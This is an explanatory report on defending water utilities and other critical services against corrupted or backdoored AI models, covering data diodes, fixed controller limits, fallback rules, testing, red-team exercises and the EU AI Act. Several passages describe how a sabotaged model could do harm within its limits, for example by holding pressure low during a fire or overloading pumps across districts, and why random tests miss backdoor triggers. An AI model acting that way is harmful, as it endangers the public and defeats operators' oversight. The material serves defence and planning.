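A firewall can let a plant send data to an AI system while blocking connections in the other direction, but someone can misconfigure the firewall or break into it. A data diode enforces the same rule physically. In a common design, the plant's end of a glass fibre has a light source but no light sensor, so it can't receive commands sent over the fibre by a hijacked model at the other end.

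But the diode also blocks useful results from coming back. If a model produces one pump schedule a day, an operator can read it on an office screen and type it into the control system. Typing in a chlorine dose every 15 minutes would be tedious, and staff would soon look for a shortcut, such as a USB stick. In its zero trust guide, CISA calls removable media a significant route of attack on isolated networks, and Stuxnet spread partly on USB sticks. A diode also gives no protection if a corrupted model recommends a harmful schedule and the operator types it in.

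CISA also recommends dividing the control network into zones that can each keep running when cut off from the outside. At Tarn Valley Water, the pumping station would need its own copy of the old fixed rule, because staff couldn't load a copy from head office if the link failed.

When an AI system has to send commands to equipment, engineers can set permissions for individual values inside the controller. A model that manages water pressure could then change the target pressure but not the alarm settings.

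### Limits that the model cannot change

Suppose an AI is allowed to set the pressure in a town's water mains between 3 and 5 bar, and to change it by at most 0.05 bar a minute. A short, fixed program in the controller checks every request and adjusts any that would break these limits. Neither the model nor its supplier can change this program. If the pressure starts at 4 bar, a fully corrupted model needs at least 20 minutes (1 ÷ 0.05) to reach 3 or 5 bar and can't go past either.

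The slow rate of change gives staff time to react. If an alarm sounds once the pressure has moved by 0.5 bar, they hear it after 10 minutes and have another 10 before the pressure reaches the limit. Thapa and colleagues argue that the important measure is the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, not just until a detector raises an alarm. Here, an operator might need four minutes to check the alarm, five to get a manager's permission and three to switch off the AI. That adds up to 12 minutes, two more than the operator has. An operator who didn't need permission could do it in seven.

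A saboteur can still do harm within the limits:

- The model could hold the pressure at 3 bar during a large fire. Each bar lifts water about 10 metres, so a tap 25 metres above the street would have only about half a bar left.
- It could move the pressure from 3 bar to 5 and back every 80 minutes, or 18 times a day, which would strain old pipes.
- If someone made the pressure sensor read 1 bar too low, the controller would show 5 bar when the real pressure was 6. A mechanical relief valve would help here, because it responds to the water itself.
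- If the same model ran ten districts, it could raise the pressure in all of them at once and overload the pumps that supply them, even though each district stayed within its own limits.

Anyone who can edit the program in the controller can also remove the limits, so the engineers' accounts need at least as much protection as the model.

The limits also restrict an uncorrupted model. If a main bursts and the pressure has to fall from 4 bar to 3 within two minutes, the AI can't lower it that fast, so an operator needs a way to do it directly. Halving the permitted rate would give staff 40 minutes instead of 20 to stop a corrupted model, but it would also slow the AI's response to the morning rise in demand, so engineers have to weigh both effects when they set the rate.

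The same approach applies outside the water sector. Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC on using conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. In finance, a limit on the total value a trading agent may sell in an hour would work similarly.

### What proof of origin leaves open

An organisation can compare digital fingerprints or verify the supplier's digital signature to check that a model file is the one the supplier released. It can also ask for a list of the software, models and data used in the product. CISA and its partners also want suppliers to tell customers about any signs they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

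These checks catch a file that someone swapped on its way to the customer, but not one that someone tampered with before the supplier signed it. The compromised SolarWinds updates, for example, carried the company's genuine signature. The attackers who tampered with LiteLLM, by contrast, bypassed its normal release process, so checking that each version came through that process might have caught the tampering. Thapa and colleagues point out that proof of origin does not show that a model will behave safely. They also consider the tools for listing an AI product's components immature, and older industrial products rarely come with such a list.

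The checks are more useful when operators control changes carefully. In its zero trust guide, CISA recommends that engineers review every change to a control system for safety and make a full backup immediately before and after it. If a new version of a model behaves oddly, the operator can restore the backup made before the change. These steps slow updates down, which matters most when an update fixes a serious flaw, so CISA wants organisations to decide in advance when an urgent fix can move faster.

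### When to switch to the fallback

Operators need a rule for when to use a fallback. CISA and its partners advise them to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example if the AI's performance falls below an agreed level. Tarn Valley might switch its pump scheduler back to the fixed rule whenever the demand forecast is more than 15 percent wrong two days in a row. Without such a rule, the person on shift has to decide whether an unusual week justifies switching, and will probably wait.

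Someone must also have the authority to make the switch at any hour. CISA recommends naming the people who may disconnect systems and agreeing beforehand on how to respond to each kind of intrusion. If intruders reach the network that runs the safety equipment, shutting down the plant may be right, because losing money is better than hurting people. If they reach only an engineer's disconnected workstation, the plant can probably keep running.

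Strict access controls can keep operators out of their own systems in an emergency. The hackers who attacked American waterworks in July 2026 locked operators out by changing passwords, and a badly designed login system could do the same by accident. CISA therefore treats emergency access as essential and suggests accounts that work for only a short time and leave a detailed record. A saboteur could also use such an account, so an alarm should sound whenever someone uses it.

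A second supplier can replace a failed product more completely than manual work can, but most organisations need one only for services that people can't run by hand for long. A hospital that could no longer read all its scans without AI might need a second supplier. Tarn Valley doesn't need one, because it can run its pumps on the old rule.

### What a run of clean tests can prove

A model that fails 1 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests in a row. So if a model passes all 300, its failure rate on similar inputs is probably below 1 percent. When a model passes every test, the likely upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so showing a rate below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

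The words "similar inputs" matter because tests on 300 mild spring days provide little evidence of how a model will perform in a heatwave. Asking the same question 300 times also provides less evidence than running 300 different tests. An update produces a model that nobody has tested yet.

A low failure rate in random tests doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger was never tested. If the trigger appears by chance in one input in 10,000, a set of 300 random tests has only a 3 percent chance of including it. A saboteur who supplies the trigger could make the model fail every time, even if its failure rate on ordinary inputs is below 1 percent.

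The limits around a model are much easier to test. The pressure program's output depends only on the current pressure and the pressure the AI requests. If engineers measure both to the nearest 0.01 bar and allow for requests from 0 to 10 bar, there are about 200,000 combinations. A computer can try all of them, and the result holds no matter what is hidden in the model. This is a good reason to put safety rules in a simple program outside the model.

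### Four kinds of exercise

In a red-team exercise, an organisation asks skilled people to attack its own systems. If they fail, there may still be a route that they missed or did not have time to find. The exercise can also cause damage. CISA warns that an ordinary network scan may knock an old industrial device offline. CISA and its partners suggest starting on equipment built for testing, moving to more realistic systems with real controllers attached, and only then testing in the working plant. Problems that exist only in the working plant may go unnoticed until that last stage.

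An organisation can get more from a red team by letting it assume that an attack on the model has already worked, so the team doesn't need to find a backdoor. The testers replace the model with a program that sends whatever commands they like, then try to do as much damage as possible. At Tarn Valley, they might discover that they can't burst a pipe but can leave the top floors without water every evening.

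Running without the AI for a day tests the staff. A successful day proves that the people on duty could manage in that day's conditions, but not that they could manage for a month. It often also reveals uses of the model that nobody had written down, such as a weekly report that takes its figures from it. If Tarn Valley has one operator on each of its three shifts, one day covers three of its eleven operators, so it needs at least four such days to include everyone. The utility should start on a quiet day and keep the AI running in the background, unconnected to the equipment, so that staff can compare their decisions with its recommendations.

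Restoring a known good model shows whether the backup works and how long recovery takes. CISA recommends regularly testing backup files on a development system. Organisations without one can at least compare the backup's fingerprint with the original's, which shows that nobody has changed the file but not that it will run. An old model may need software that the company has since replaced, or a licence that has expired. A successful restoration also can't prove that the model was sound when it was saved. If someone poisoned the training data in January, every copy saved since may contain the fault, so the company should keep several older versions. Customers of a model that runs only on its developer's computers can't do this test themselves and have to ask the developer to show that it can restore an earlier version.

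In a sector-wide drill, many organisations act as though they had all lost the same supplier on the same day. The drill can reveal that six water companies plan to call the same contractor, or that every bank's second choice is the same product, which no company could discover by testing on its own. Thapa and colleagues recommend coordinated exercises, and NERC already runs a large one for the North American grid every two years. In the example of ten firms sharing one supplier, the case for sharing depended on how much longer a joint recovery takes, which a realistic drill could roughly estimate. Many drills, however, are discussions around a table, which can test whether people know whom to call but not whether the pumps will start.

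CISA advises organisations to review their incident plans every three months and to test them at least once a year, and also when the danger rises, such as during international tension.

### How safeguards wear out

A safeguard can pass its tests in the first year and be nearly useless by the third, without anyone having decided to weaken it.

#### Approval becomes routine

Tarn Valley's chlorine adviser makes 96 recommendations a day. If a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all takes eight hours. Operators have other work, so they click "accept" without checking properly. The warning sign for this is a nearly perfect acceptance rate combined with very short decision times.

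The utility could ask for approval only when the dose changes by more than 10 percent, since telling operators to be more careful won't solve the problem. A saboteur might then raise the dose by 9 percent at a time, so the controller should also limit the total change in a day. With perhaps three requests a day instead of 96, the operator would have time to check them.

The utility can also test operators' attention directly by inserting a few wrong recommendations that the controller will block even if an operator accepts them. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. An operator who misses three out of ten planted errors would probably miss real ones too.

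#### Manual skills fade

CISA and its partners name this danger but give no figures for how fast it happens. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. Running a pump is also a different skill from reading an image. Still, the two periods were only months apart, which suggests that an annual practice day may not be enough.

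Early warning signs include a fall in the number of people who have done the job by hand in the past six months and practice sessions that take longer each year. A utility should also worry if the same two veterans always volunteer for the manual shift, because the sessions will go well until they retire, even if nobody else can do the job.

#### The second supplier uses the same cloud

Two independent suppliers that each have a 2 percent yearly chance of failing will both fail in only 0.04 percent of years. If both rent computers from one cloud company with a 0.5 percent yearly chance of failing, the chance that both fail in a year rises to about 0.54 percent, so paying for two suppliers gives the customer much less protection than it expects.

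Two suppliers can come to rely on the same underlying service after the customer has signed, when one of them moves to a cheaper cloud or is bought by another company. A clear warning sign is both products having problems at the same hour. In October 2025, a fault in one AWS region disrupted the messaging app Signal, several British banks and many other unrelated services on the same morning. Before an outage happens, customers can ask both suppliers each year which cloud, region, login service and underlying model they use, and treat a refusal to answer as another warning sign.

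### Does defensive AI make up for the risk?

Supporters of AI in essential services argue, with some justification, that it also helps to defend them. AI can sort security alerts, notice unusual behaviour and find flaws in software before attackers do. At the large Polish heat plant in December 2025, security software stopped the wiper, although CERT Polska does not credit AI in its account. Attackers also have AI, and a small utility without its own security staff may have no other way to watch its network all night.

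But defensive AI is itself a target. Sharma and Pursiainen note that AI can improve defences while giving attackers more to attack. Defensive AI has to monitor most of the network, and some products can also disconnect machines or block accounts. A saboteur who controls such a product could use it to shut down the plant. Even without control, a saboteur might cause it to disconnect healthy equipment by faking signs of an intrusion. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI-run relays could do similar harm on a power grid.

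A lot depends on whether the defensive AI can act by itself. Suppose a company has a 3 percent chance each year of a break-in that stops its service for two days. Its expected loss is 0.06 days of service a year. The table compares two ways of using defensive AI, again with invented figures.

| Arrangement | Expected loss from break-ins | Expected loss from attacks on the defensive AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
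| No defensive AI | 0.06 days | None | 0.06 days |
| AI stops 60% of break-ins by disconnecting machines, but has a 0.5% chance of causing a ten-day shutdown | 0.024 days | 0.05 days | 0.074 days |
| AI only raises alarms, so staff stop 40% of break-ins | 0.036 days | Close to none | 0.036 days |

The more powerful product stops more break-ins but leaves this company slightly worse off than having no defensive AI. If the chance of a shutdown were 0.2 percent instead of 0.5 percent, its total would fall to 0.044 days, which is better than having no defensive AI but still worse than using alarms alone. The result would be different at a company where nobody reads the alarms at night.

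False alarms can also cancel the benefit. If a detector checks a million events a day and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them, staff get 1,000 false alarms daily, which would take 167 hours to investigate at ten minutes each. A real attack might happen once in several years, so almost every alarm would be false. CISA and its partners therefore tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of real events.

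Control networks often allow a simpler defence. Their normal behaviour changes little, so engineers can list the valid commands and set an alarm for everything else. CISA compares this to the design of simple safety systems. An attacker can't poison such a list through training data, but someone with access could edit it. The list also won't catch harmful use of a valid command. A learned detector may catch more, but its training data must cover every normal way of running the plant. Otherwise, it may flag an annual maintenance shutdown as an attack.

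The claim that defensive AI offsets the added exposure is therefore plausible for products that only monitor and report, as long as someone acts on the reports. It is much weaker for products that can shut systems down. If a thousand utilities buy the same defensive product, each may suffer fewer break-ins, but the public could still be worse off because a single bad update could stop them all. In 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update accidentally caused this kind of widespread failure.

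### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these safeguards compulsory. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, including as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

The term "safety component" excludes much AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current definition, which covers a component that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The Act's introductory text gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. Tarn Valley's chlorine adviser would probably qualify too. A model that only schedules pumps for cheap electricity might not, unless its failure would endanger people. The introductory text also excludes components used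 solely for cybersecurity, so most defensive AI would not count as high-risk under this heading, even if it could shut down a plant. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it resistant to outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning, tampering with ready-made models and adversarial examples. Suppliers can use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article sets no numerical thresholds, so what counts as "appropriate" will depend largely on technical standards. CISA and its partners noted in December 2025 that existing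 AI standards mostly suit office systems rather than industrial ones.

Other articles require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, although Sharma and Pursiainen explain that the Act does not ban fully automatic operation. Where relevant, the system must have built-in limits that it can't override, much like those in the pressure example. The organisation that uses the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must keep the records it produces. For critical infrastructure, the supplier generally checks its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

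These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. AI built into some regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, has until August 2028. Systems already on the market before the relevant deadline generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate, later deadline. A private utility that installs a model in early 2027 could therefore run it for years without Article 15 applying.

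Suppliers will also have to report serious incidents, but disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is "serious and irreversible", according to Osborne Clarke's text. If sabotage stopped a town's water for a week and the utility then recovered fully, the incident might not qualify unless it also seriously harmed someone's health, property or the environment, or breached fundamental rights. A failed attempt wouldn't qualify either, although it might be the best warning other utilities could get. Until December 2027, a utility that wants the protections in Article 15 has to write them into its contracts, and it will still have to do so for older systems after that.
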